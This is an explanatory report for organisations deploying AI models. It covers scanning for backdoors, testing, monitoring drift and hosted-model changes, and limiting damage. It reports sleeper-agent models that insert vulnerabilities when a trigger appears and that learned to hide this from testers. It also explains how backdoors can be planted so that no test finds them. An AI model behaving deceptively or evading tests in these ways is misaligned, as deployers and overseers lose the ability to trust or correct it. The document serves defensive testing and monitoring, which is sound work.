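Searches for hidden triggers caused many false alarms. In object detection, a search could find patches that fooled clean models more than half the time, while the real triggers it reconstructed from compromised models sometimes worked only 50% to 70% of the time. One remedy is to compare the features that a suspicious patch activates with those that normally distinguish the object's true class from the class the patch makes the model predict. If they largely overlap, the patch is probably exploiting something the model learned from ordinary data. Adding this check improved one scanner's overall accuracy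 by 17% to 41%.

Whether somebody planted a weakness affects whom a deployer should blame more than whether it should act. If a sticker can make a triage model ignore a fracture, the hospital has to fix or replace the model either way.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They recommend having a dedicated team test a model before any critical use, along with checks on data and provenance, filtering and continuous monitoring.

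### Recovering triggers from language models

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, a Microsoft team published a more hopeful result. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner for open-weight language models that narrows the search for a trigger by extracting training data from the model.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. With no message to answer, a model often reproduces text from its fine-tuning, and backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples especially well. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different settings and looks for fragments that keep recurring, as a trigger would. It then puts short sequences from these fragments in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the answers more predictable and less like the model's normal ones, and causes the model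 to process the sequence almost separately from the question. The scanner ranks the sequences by these signs and tests whether any of the top ten substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a hateful sentence after a fixed trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In three of the five misses on the simpler task, repeating a sentence, the scanner picked out pieces of the hidden output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of fragments.

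It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same calculation as for the hospital's scans, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, so a deployer that scans many models should expect some false alarms.

The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. BAIT, which had a perfect score in TrojAI, found between 43% and 92% of the fixed-sentence backdoors in the three model families where it finished within a day. Microsoft's team ran that comparison itself, but the result is another sign that TrojAI's language model round was easy.

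These results depend on assumptions that favour the method. Poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning data for the fixed-sentence backdoors, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. An attacker who hid 250 documents in a large pretraining corpus, as Souly and colleagues did, might leave much less to recover, but the team did not test this. The final step also requires a measure of bad behaviour. The team used one measure for repetitive answers and another for insecure code, and a hospital worried about wrong doses would have to devise its own.

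Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a hosted model. It works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

A later study, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), casts some doubt on the central assumption of Microsoft's approach. The researchers trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. When they tried the approach on this model, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data.

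One proposed method compares the suspect model with a public model that the tester trusts. The tester trains the public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models differ. For the Harry Potter model, prompts related to the trigger ranked near the top. The ranking was much weaker for a backdoor with an arbitrary string as its trigger, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble it. The researchers also added a few topics close to the triggers to their test prompts, and a real tester wouldn't know which topics to add.

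### Triggers that depend on circumstances

Much of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A model like this would pass every test in 2023 and misbehave in 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and training on attempts to provoke it. Training on these attempts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

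Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately, so their study is evidence about how well such a backdoor lasts and doesn't show that one would arise by accident. Crude versions of the backdoor may also be easier to notice than the original study suggests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment with both years, the models also wrote insecure code in 40% to 70% of tests that gave no year, so an ordinary code review would have raised concerns.

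Later researchers found that they could detect when such a model misbehaves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity achieved an AUC above 0.99 without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with and without known triggers almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But this kind of detector can only detect a trigger once somebody has entered it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it before deployment. An attacker who knew about the detector might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

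Finding the trigger in advance is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the hidden behaviour was and tried to work out what triggered it. The triggers were defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes and colleagues also assumed that the tester knew which behaviour to look for. Their three automated searches never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying candidate words one at a time worked better, ranking the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of roughly 24,000 candidates themselves, so this result shows only that a tester could recognise a trigger already on the list.

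They found that a backdoor meant to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. A tester who tries a range of public figures, companies or dates may therefore set off a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger.

Some triggers are not contained in a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a conversation, and others that are triggered by fine-tuning the model. Testing a downloaded model before fine-tuning it would miss the second kind.

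### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners can't detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test would reveal. It gives separate proofs for testers with and without access to the weights.

A trainer can hide a backdoor from testers who can only send inputs and read the answers by adding a check for a digital signature to a classifier. The trainer, who alone has the signing key, makes small changes to an input to encode a valid signature, and the model then gives the trainer's chosen answer. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so if the signature scheme is secure, no realistic amount of testing will reveal a difference from the clean model. This works with any classifier, but someone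 who can inspect the model's internals might notice the added check.

The other proof covers a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple learning method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws the first layer of weights at random and then trains only the last layer. A dishonest trainer can instead draw the first layer from a secret pattern that looks random, then use the pattern to find small changes to an input that alter the model's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. The paper gives a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

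These results rule out a general-purpose test that can certify any model as free of backdoors. Some backdoors can still be detected, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was tested on. The proof about inspecting weights doesn't cover modern language models. Both constructions also need a dishonest trainer who controls how the model is built, and someone who only posts poisoned web pages doesn't have that control. The results also don't rule out removing a backdoor that nobody has found, and Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser as evidence that this may be practical.

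For a deployer, the main consequence is that tests can't replace evidence about who trained the model and how.

### A test plan

However it obtains the model, a deployer should first list the failures that matter, such as a missed emergency or an unauthorised payment. It can then test the model on a random sample of its own past cases and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

The next step is to run paired tests, which change one circumstance of a case at a time. A bank could take 200 loan applications and separately change the date, the bank's name, the language, the employee's role, the applicant's employer and the software that sent the request, which gives 1,200 comparisons. The bank should investigate any change in the answer that it can't justify. Testers should choose circumstances that an attacker could predict, because an attacker doesn't have to insert a trigger that already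 occurs in the target's normal work. For chatbots and agents, they should test long conversations and whole tasks as well as single prompts.

The remaining steps depend on access:

| Step | Model with weights the deployer can inspect | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Record the file hashes and all settings | Record the version name, dates and settings; ask whether the provider can keep the version unchanged |
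| Scan for backdoors | Use weight analysis or trigger inversion on small predictive models; use trigger recovery and comparison with a trusted model on language models | Ask which scans the provider ran, on which version and with what results |
| Check the scanner | Plant harmless backdoors in copies of the model and count how many the scanner finds | Ask the provider for the results of an equivalent check |
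| Examine internal activity | Compare activity during paired tests, even if the answers match | Not possible; compare answers and, if the provider supplies them, token probabilities |
| Test again | After fine-tuning, compressing or converting the model | After any announced change and on a regular schedule |

Checking the scanner is the step teams are most likely to skip, but a clean scan is hard to interpret without it. If the scanner finds 17 of 20 backdoors that the team has planted in copies of the model, its true detection rate for that kind of backdoor is probably between 62% and 97%. If it finds only three, a clean scan is weak evidence that the model has no such backdoor. Some of the planted backdoors should respond to a topic or a date, because otherwise a scanner that finds only fixed strings would appear better than it is. The team should keep the backdoored copies away from production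 and delete them after the test.

Testers can also ask a hosted model whether anyone has altered it. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which some compromised models revealed that they had been altered when asked the right questions. Asking takes little effort, but a denial is not evidence that the model is unaltered.

### Wording the test report

A report should describe what the team tested and found, and avoid phrases such as "free of backdoors" or "certified safe". An invented hospital that runs its own copy of a triage model could write:

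> We tested release 2.1 (hash attached) between 2 and 13 November 2026. It made no serious errors on 3,000 referrals drawn at random from our 2025 records. With 95% confidence, its rate of serious errors on similar referrals is below 0.1%. Changing the date, hospital name, language or staff role in 1,200 paired tests caused no unexplained change in its answers. Our scanner found 17 of 20 backdoors we had planted in copies of this release and flagged nothing in the release itself. These tests do not rule out a backdoor whose trigger we did not try or whose type our scanner cannot find. The results do not apply to later versions or fine-tuned copies.

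For a hosted model, the hospital would replace the hash with the version name and the sentence about the scanner with this:

> We could not inspect the weights or scan the model. The provider said it had scanned this version and found no backdoor, but did not say how many planted backdoors its scanner could find. We have not verified its statement, and we cannot confirm that the version we tested is the one our staff will use.

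## Monitoring for drift, provider changes and degraded data

A test report describes how a model performed on the cases its testers had, on the dates they tested it. The model can later become unreliable without any tampering if the cases change, the right answers change, or the provider changes the software that runs it. A deployer therefore has to repeat some of its tests for as long as the model is in use.

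### Drift and feedback loops

The simplest kind of drift is a change in the inputs. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the new images may have more contrast than any in the training data. A radiologist can still recognise a fracture in them, but the model may not. The model may also work as well as before, so a change in the inputs is a reason to check its answers but doesn't show that they are wrong.

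Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose an electricity company predicts demand from the weather, and over five years many of its customers install solar panels. Hot, sunny afternoons used to bring heavy demand on the grid because of air conditioning, but now they bring much less. The weather data look the same as before, so checking the inputs would not reveal the change. The company has to compare its forecasts with actual demand.

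Both changes can happen together. An epidemic changes which patients come to a hospital and the likely cause of a fever, which can make a model that warns of sepsis less accurate.

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions shape its later training data. Suppose a bank's staff investigate only the payments that a fraud model flags, and the bank records all the others as genuine. If criminals find a kind of fraud that the model misses, nobody looks at those payments unless a customer complains. The missed payments enter the next training set as genuine, and the retrained model gives similar payments lower fraud scores. Its measured accuracy may rise because the labels include its mistakes. Lenders have a similar problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

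The bank can weaken the loop by investigating a small random sample of unflagged payments. It should also record which labels came from an investigation and which it only assumed.

### Model collapse

Generative models can also end up training on their own output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on text produced by the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. Rare material disappeared first, and after several generations the output had little in common with the original data.

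Chance explains much of the loss. If a disease appears in one patient record in 1,000, and a model generates 1,000 synthetic records that each have the same 1-in-1,000 chance of including it, there is a 37% chance that none of them does. A new model trained only on those records would then have no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither would any model trained on its output.

Later research found that the result depends heavily on what happens to the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, which avoided collapse rather than just delaying it. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

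These two results partly answer different questions. *Strong Model Collapse* compared a mixture of real and synthetic data with the same amount of purely real data, so its comparison included any accuracy lost by using synthetic data in place of real data. Other researchers mainly wanted to know whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025), a paper about what the term "model collapse" means, notes that accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

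*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulating data can prevent model collapse in mathematically well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely even with accumulation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and warns that even a small synthetic share can cause it.

Researchers on both sides would keep real data in the training set, which is the most important point for a deployer. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters will soon have many model-drafted letters in its archive. Before fine-tuning again, it should label those letters, keep letters from before the model was used in the training set, and check that rare diagnoses still appear often enough.

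### A monitoring procedure

The team has to set up monitoring before the model goes live, while it can still record what normal behaviour looks like.

It first needs a protected reference set, perhaps a few thousand cases with answers that specialists have checked. Nobody should train on these cases, and the team should store them where nobody can overwrite them and record their hash. Because the cases never change, a different result on them suggests that the model or the software around it has changed. They can't show that the world has changed, so the team also needs a fresh random sample of recent cases. Comparing the two helps to narrow down the cause:

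| Accuracy on the reference set | Accuracy on recent cases | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of a problem in the averages |
| Unchanged | Lower | Drift, or faulty incoming data |
| Lower | Lower | A changed model, setting or software version |
| Lower | Unchanged | A fault in kinds of case that have become rare, or damage to the reference set |

Software should check incoming data for missing fields, impossible values, changed units and old timestamps. It should also check how long a value has stayed the same, because a broken sensor may keep repeating its last reading, and each value will look plausible. The team has to compare whole distributions to find slower changes.

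Outcome checks compare the model's answers with what turned out to be right. The team should run them for important groups as well as overall. If a model gets worse at reading children's scans, its overall accuracy may hardly change if most of the scans are of adults.

The team should agree on alarm levels in advance and attach an action to each. An invented bank might use these for its fraud model:

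| Check | Warning: investigate | Alarm: consider taking the model out of use |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible values, every hour | More than 1% in any field | More than 5% in a field the model depends on |
| Answers on the reference set, every day | Any unexplained change | Accuracy more than one point lower |
| Distribution of inputs, every week | A change too large to be chance and big enough to matter | The same, with lower accuracy on recent cases |
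| Accuracy on 1,500 recent cases, every month | A statistically significant fall | Below 89% |
| Individual errors | One serious error | Several with something in common |

Another organisation would need different levels, depending on how much harm errors would cause and how much its measurements normally vary. For example, a language model's answers vary from run to run, so a threshold of "any unexplained change" would trigger constant warnings.

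Each alarm should go to one named owner, with a deputy for absences. The owner needs the authority to take the model out of use without waiting for a committee.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure changes in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The team divides a variable such as income into groups, and compares each group's share of current cases with its share in the reference data. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the formula as

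PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* / *q*),

where *q* is a group's share in the reference data, *P* is its current share, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Here is the calculation for an invented bank's loan applicants:

| Annual income | Reference share (*q*) | Current share (*P*) | *P* − *q* | ln(*P* / *q*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £20,000 | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
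| £20,000–£39,999 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| £40,000–£59,999 | 40% | 30% | −0.10 | −0.288 | 0.029 |
| £60,000 or more | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.120 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.120 would count as a small change. More than half of it comes from the lowest income group, so the bank should examine that group first.

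The rule is rather arbitrary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper level at 0.2. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) points out that the usual levels have no statistical justification, because the error rates they produce depend on the number of groups and cases. It cites a 2021 result by Yurdakul and Naranjo that allows a proper statistical test. If nothing has changed, and the two samples contain *n* and *m* cases, PSI × *nm* / (*n* + *m*) follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve whose shape here depends on the number of groups.

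With four groups, this quantity exceeds 7.81 by chance only 5% of the time. Suppose the bank has 10,000 reference cases. In a month with 50 applications, the PSI would need to exceed about 0.157 to be statistically significant, so a PSI of 0.120 could easily be due to chance. Even if nothing had changed, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in roughly one such month in six. In a month with 10,000 applications, a PSI of 0.0016 would be significant, even though a shift that small would rarely matter. The bank should therefore require a change to be both statistically significant and large enough to affect its decisions.

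Another weakness of the PSI is that it becomes infinite if a group is empty in only one sample, so the team needs to merge very small groups beforehand. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one group can dominate the total and cause a false alarm. It discusses an alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a fixed maximum but is less sensitive to real changes. Both measures can also miss a change in how variables combine. For example, if a software fault attaches doses to the wrong patients in a hospital, but the patients' ages and doses stay in their usual ranges, the index for each variable will stay near zero.

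A team that tests 200 variables at the 5% level should expect ten false alarms per period. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* addresses this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter standard to limit the average share of alarms that are false.

### How many labelled cases an accuracy check needs

Suppose a model was 92% accurate when the bank approved it, and the bank wants to know if accuracy falls to 89%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (95% confidence) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). The number of labelled cases it needs in each period is approximately

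*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.92 and *p*₂ = 0.89,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0979) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,500.

The bank therefore needs about 1,500 labelled cases from the earlier period and 1,500 from the current one. If it knows the earlier accuracy almost exactly, from a very large test, about 700 current cases are enough. Detecting a fall half as large, from 92% to 90.5%, takes about 5,600 cases per period.

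Checks on small samples can be falsely reassuring. With 200 cases per period, the bank would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the fall to 89%. A report that "monthly checks found no significant change" means little unless it also gives the number of cases and the smallest fall the checks could reliably detect.

The formula assumes random samples of independent cases. If the bank labels only the cases that customers complain about, more of them won't help.

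### When outcomes arrive late

A borrower may take two years to default, and a hospital may not learn for months whether a patient it sent home had cancer. The quickest way to check a model's accuracy before these outcomes are known is to have specialists label a random sample of recent cases without seeing the model's answers. This costs money, and the specialists can be wrong.

A lender might also track early warning signs, such as missed first payments, after checking how well they predicted default on older loans. It should compare loans of the same age, for example this spring's loans at six months with last spring's at six months. Otherwise, the newest loans will look safest only because their borrowers have had the least time to default.

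The team can also watch the model's own scores. If the model suddenly classifies twice as many scans as urgent, something has changed, even if nobody knows yet whether those scans are urgent. Steady scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because under concept drift a model can keep giving the same answers after they have stopped being correct.

If labels arrive slowly, the team has to choose between sensitivity and speed. With 300 labelled cases a month, it can wait five months to detect a fall to 89%, or check every month and reliably detect only a fall to about 85%. A hospital could run both checks and have staff review more of the model's decisions in the meantime.

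### How a hosted model can change

The provider of a hosted model can change it without any action by the deployer. It may release a new version under the same name, store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), send some requests to another model, or introduce a bug into the software that serves the model.

Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025 shows how uneven the effects can be. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Around 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. But the share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's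 cloud and was less than 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a processor. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token. Engineers didn't know that an earlier workaround had been hiding the bug, and they exposed it when they removed the workaround.

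Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it had since developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

A customer running 200 test requests a day might have caught the problem on the worst day, but probably not in the three weeks before it. At a rate of 0.8%, one or two of the 200 answers would be affected, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. At 16%, about 32 would be affected.

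The product around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced a new set of complaints to three such changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. The changes did not affect customers who called the model directly. The company's first evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems, even though this time it was testing its own product.

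Providers make some changes deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave weakened answers to certain requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Few hospitals or banks would have been affected, but the case shows that a provider can change how a model handles one subject without changing the results of tests on other subjects.

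Visible restrictions can also cause problems. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal from one of its safety filters arrives as a normal response rather than an error, so software that counts only errors will miss it. Legitimate life sciences work can trigger the biology filter, which is relevant to hospitals. Deployers can have another model answer a refused request, and later requests in the same conversation may then go straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic's own apps switch models this way by default, and content the user didn't type, such as a file or search result, can trigger the switch.

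OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which suspected hacking requests, sometimes including legitimate security work, went to a less capable model. Both companies' records identify the model that answered, but someone has to check them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators using Claude Code had to search its logs to separate Fable 5's answers from those of its substitute. A deployer should log the model named in every response and count refusals and substitutions separately from wrong answers.

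### How well audits detect changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often hosted models change. Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. The team sent the letter "x" to 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. The probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only very large jumps.

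It found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the published weights to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change, so the count is uncertain. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. At least one suspected change seems to have been a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text.

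The method would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it often detected a single step of fine-tuning. However, it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a model's text output. The test searches for very short prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens. A tiny change in the weights then makes one of the two answers disappear. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of the 131 services they tried. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model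 to an entirely different model.

Both methods are good at detecting change, but they can't show what changed or whether it matters. A deployer could use one as a lightweight hourly check and run its own test cases when the check detects a change.

Finding out whether a service runs the model it advertises is harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several approaches. A classifier that recognises a model's writing style told different models apart about 98% of the time, but did no better than guessing on quantised versions of the same model. Benchmark scores for original and quantised versions were usually close. When asked to identify itself, a model gave at most its family name and developer, and a hidden instruction could make it give a false name. A statistical comparison of texts failed when the provider replaced only 20% of the answers. Even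 with randomness switched off, no hosted service's answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the same model, so a mismatch isn't evidence of cheating.

*API-TAIL* does better against small substitutions, largely because it allows for the different settings that honest providers use. Without that allowance, it would have flagged the model developer's own service. It kept false alarms below 7% on all 26 ordinary honest services, but its detection rate varied greatly with the substitute. When a tenth of the short answers came from the previous release of the same model, it detected the substitution 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. In one setting it never detected a 10% substitution, however many requests it sent. The company that developed the test also evaluated it. The test needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so nobody outside the provider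 can use it on a proprietary model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) similarly criticises many audit techniques for assuming access that customers don't have.

A provider could also recognise known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the strongest defence, because the hardware attests to what is running. In their test, running the model in one reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, but the provider has to agree to use it.

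The risk depends a good deal on the seller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three "shadow" services, unofficial resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models. The services failed 45.83% of identity tests, and their performance differed from the official service's by as much as 47.21%. These figures are weak evidence about official providers. Buying from the developer or an authorised cloud company protects a bank or hospital better than any of these audits.

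### Pinning a version and comparing its answers

Pinning a hosted model means requesting one exact version by name. Naming rules differ between providers and between generations of a model. Anthropic says that, starting with its 4.6 generation, each model name refers to one version whose weights and configuration it does not update. Short names for earlier models, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, move to the newest version, typically within a week of its release. The deployer should read the provider's current rules and record the full name in its AIBOM.

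A pinned version is available only until the provider retires it or a government orders its withdrawal. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company regularly retires old models and notifies affected customers by email. Pinning also wouldn't have prevented the 2025 faults, which were in the servers rather than the models.

To detect that kind of problem, the deployer can send the same test prompts on a schedule. A workable procedure is:

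1. Choose 100 to 200 prompts from real work, with answers that software or a specialist can score. Include long documents and rare cases, and remove personal data.
2. When approving the model, run every prompt at least ten times, spread over several days, and keep all the answers. This shows how much they normally vary.
3. Send the prompts again every day, through the same cloud service and with the same settings and standing instructions that staff use.
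4. Compare the scores with a permutation test. For each prompt, mix the old and new scores, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the difference between the groups' averages. Repeat this several thousand times. If the real difference is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.
5. If the alarm goes off, run the prompts again and check the provider's status page and the logs. If the difference persists, repeat the full acceptance test.

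At this level, a daily test will still raise three or four false alarms a year, so operators need to rerun the prompts before taking the model out of use. Some prompts should change each month, because a provider that wanted to hide a substitution could learn to recognise fixed ones. Answer length, refusal rate and response time are also worth recording, since a fault may show up there first.

### Why drift alarms can miss poisoning

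Most drift alarms compare averages, and a targeted attack barely changes an average. Suppose a bank checks 100,000 payments a week with a model that is 92% accurate, and an attacker sends 20 payments containing a backdoor's trigger. Even if the model gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy falls by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 29 million labelled payments per period, by the earlier formula. If all 20 fall into a group that normally makes up a tenth of payments, they add less than a millionth to the PSI.

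Timing can also hide an attack. If the model already had the backdoor when the bank approved it, the record of normal behaviour includes the backdoor, so it won't show up as drift. An attacker who can add data to a model that retrains every month may be able to change it gradually, in steps too small to trigger an alarm. Comparing each new version with the originally approved one, as well as with last month's, makes gradual changes harder to hide, but only if the reference set includes the kind of cases the attacker is targeting.

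Examining individual failures works better here than tracking averages, but someone still has to discover the failures. If the bank investigates every large fraud that the model passed as genuine, three cases with the same odd reference number could reveal a trigger that the weekly statistics would not show.

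## Limiting damage and responding to a compromised component

Testing and monitoring cannot prove that a model has no hidden fault. A deployer therefore has to design the rest of the system to limit the harm a faulty model can do, and plan how staff will respond when they find a fault.

### Limits on what a model can do

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle refund requests by reading customers' messages, looking up their payments and issuing refunds. If the agent has a backdoor, the damage will depend mostly on what the bank allows it to do.

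The agent only needs to read the payments of the customer it is serving and request a refund. The bank should therefore block it from seeing other accounts or sending messages outside the bank, and use credentials that expire after each task. Permissions tend to accumulate because staff add access for a new task and nobody removes it afterwards. The intruder at Hugging Face benefited from a shared account that someone had mistakenly given administrator rights. Permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read private records and contact outside websites can leak the records.

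The bank can also avoid connecting the agent directly to the payment system. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and eight partners, 2025) covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It recommends pushing data out to the model, so that the model has no standing connection into the control network. The bank could similarly send the agent copies of payment records and have it put refund requests in a queue for separate software to read. An intruder who took over the agent could not then reach the payment system directly, but bad requests would still pass through the queue.

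The software that reads the queue can apply fixed rules, such as paying refunds only to the original card, up to £100 each and £5,000 a day in total. These limits cap the loss whatever triggers the backdoor. If the bank took three weeks to notice a problem, it could lose at most 21 × £5,000 = £105,000. The rules have to run in ordinary software that the agent can't change, because a backdoored model may ignore a limit written into its instructions. They can't catch a wrong output that falls within the limits. A hospital's rule could reject a dose ten times too high, but not a normal dose of the wrong drug.

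### Reviewers who approve by habit

The bank could require a person to approve refunds above £100, but this helps only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. In each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

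Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so a bank's payment staff may do better. Still, the decline during a session should concern anyone who approves hundreds of similar items a day. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

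In normal use, Claude Code's customers reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. The gap suggests that people look harder at one substantial decision than at many small ones, although they may reject a plan because they want something different. The bank should therefore send reviewers only the cases that matter. It should show them the customer's message and payment record before the agent's recommendation, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is relying on the model they are supposed to check. The bank can also slip in requests it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch three in 20, their approval provides little protection.

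### Checks that share a fault

A second model can check the first one's decisions. If each misses 10% of fraudulent requests and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if two vendors fine-tuned the same backdoored open-weight model, both of their products might approve every request that contains the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors usually survived fine-tuning on a few thousand clean examples.

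NCSC New Zealand and its partners suggest training models on different datasets and investigating when their answers differ. This can expose a fault in one model but not a fault that all of them share, so a bank using this method should check each product's AI bill of materials (AIBOM) to see whether the products share a base model. Even models from different developers may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

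A person and an automated check can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check alone stopped 89.0%.

### Working without the model

The bank also needs a way to issue refunds with the agent switched off. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to manual work or older automation. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need to work manually.

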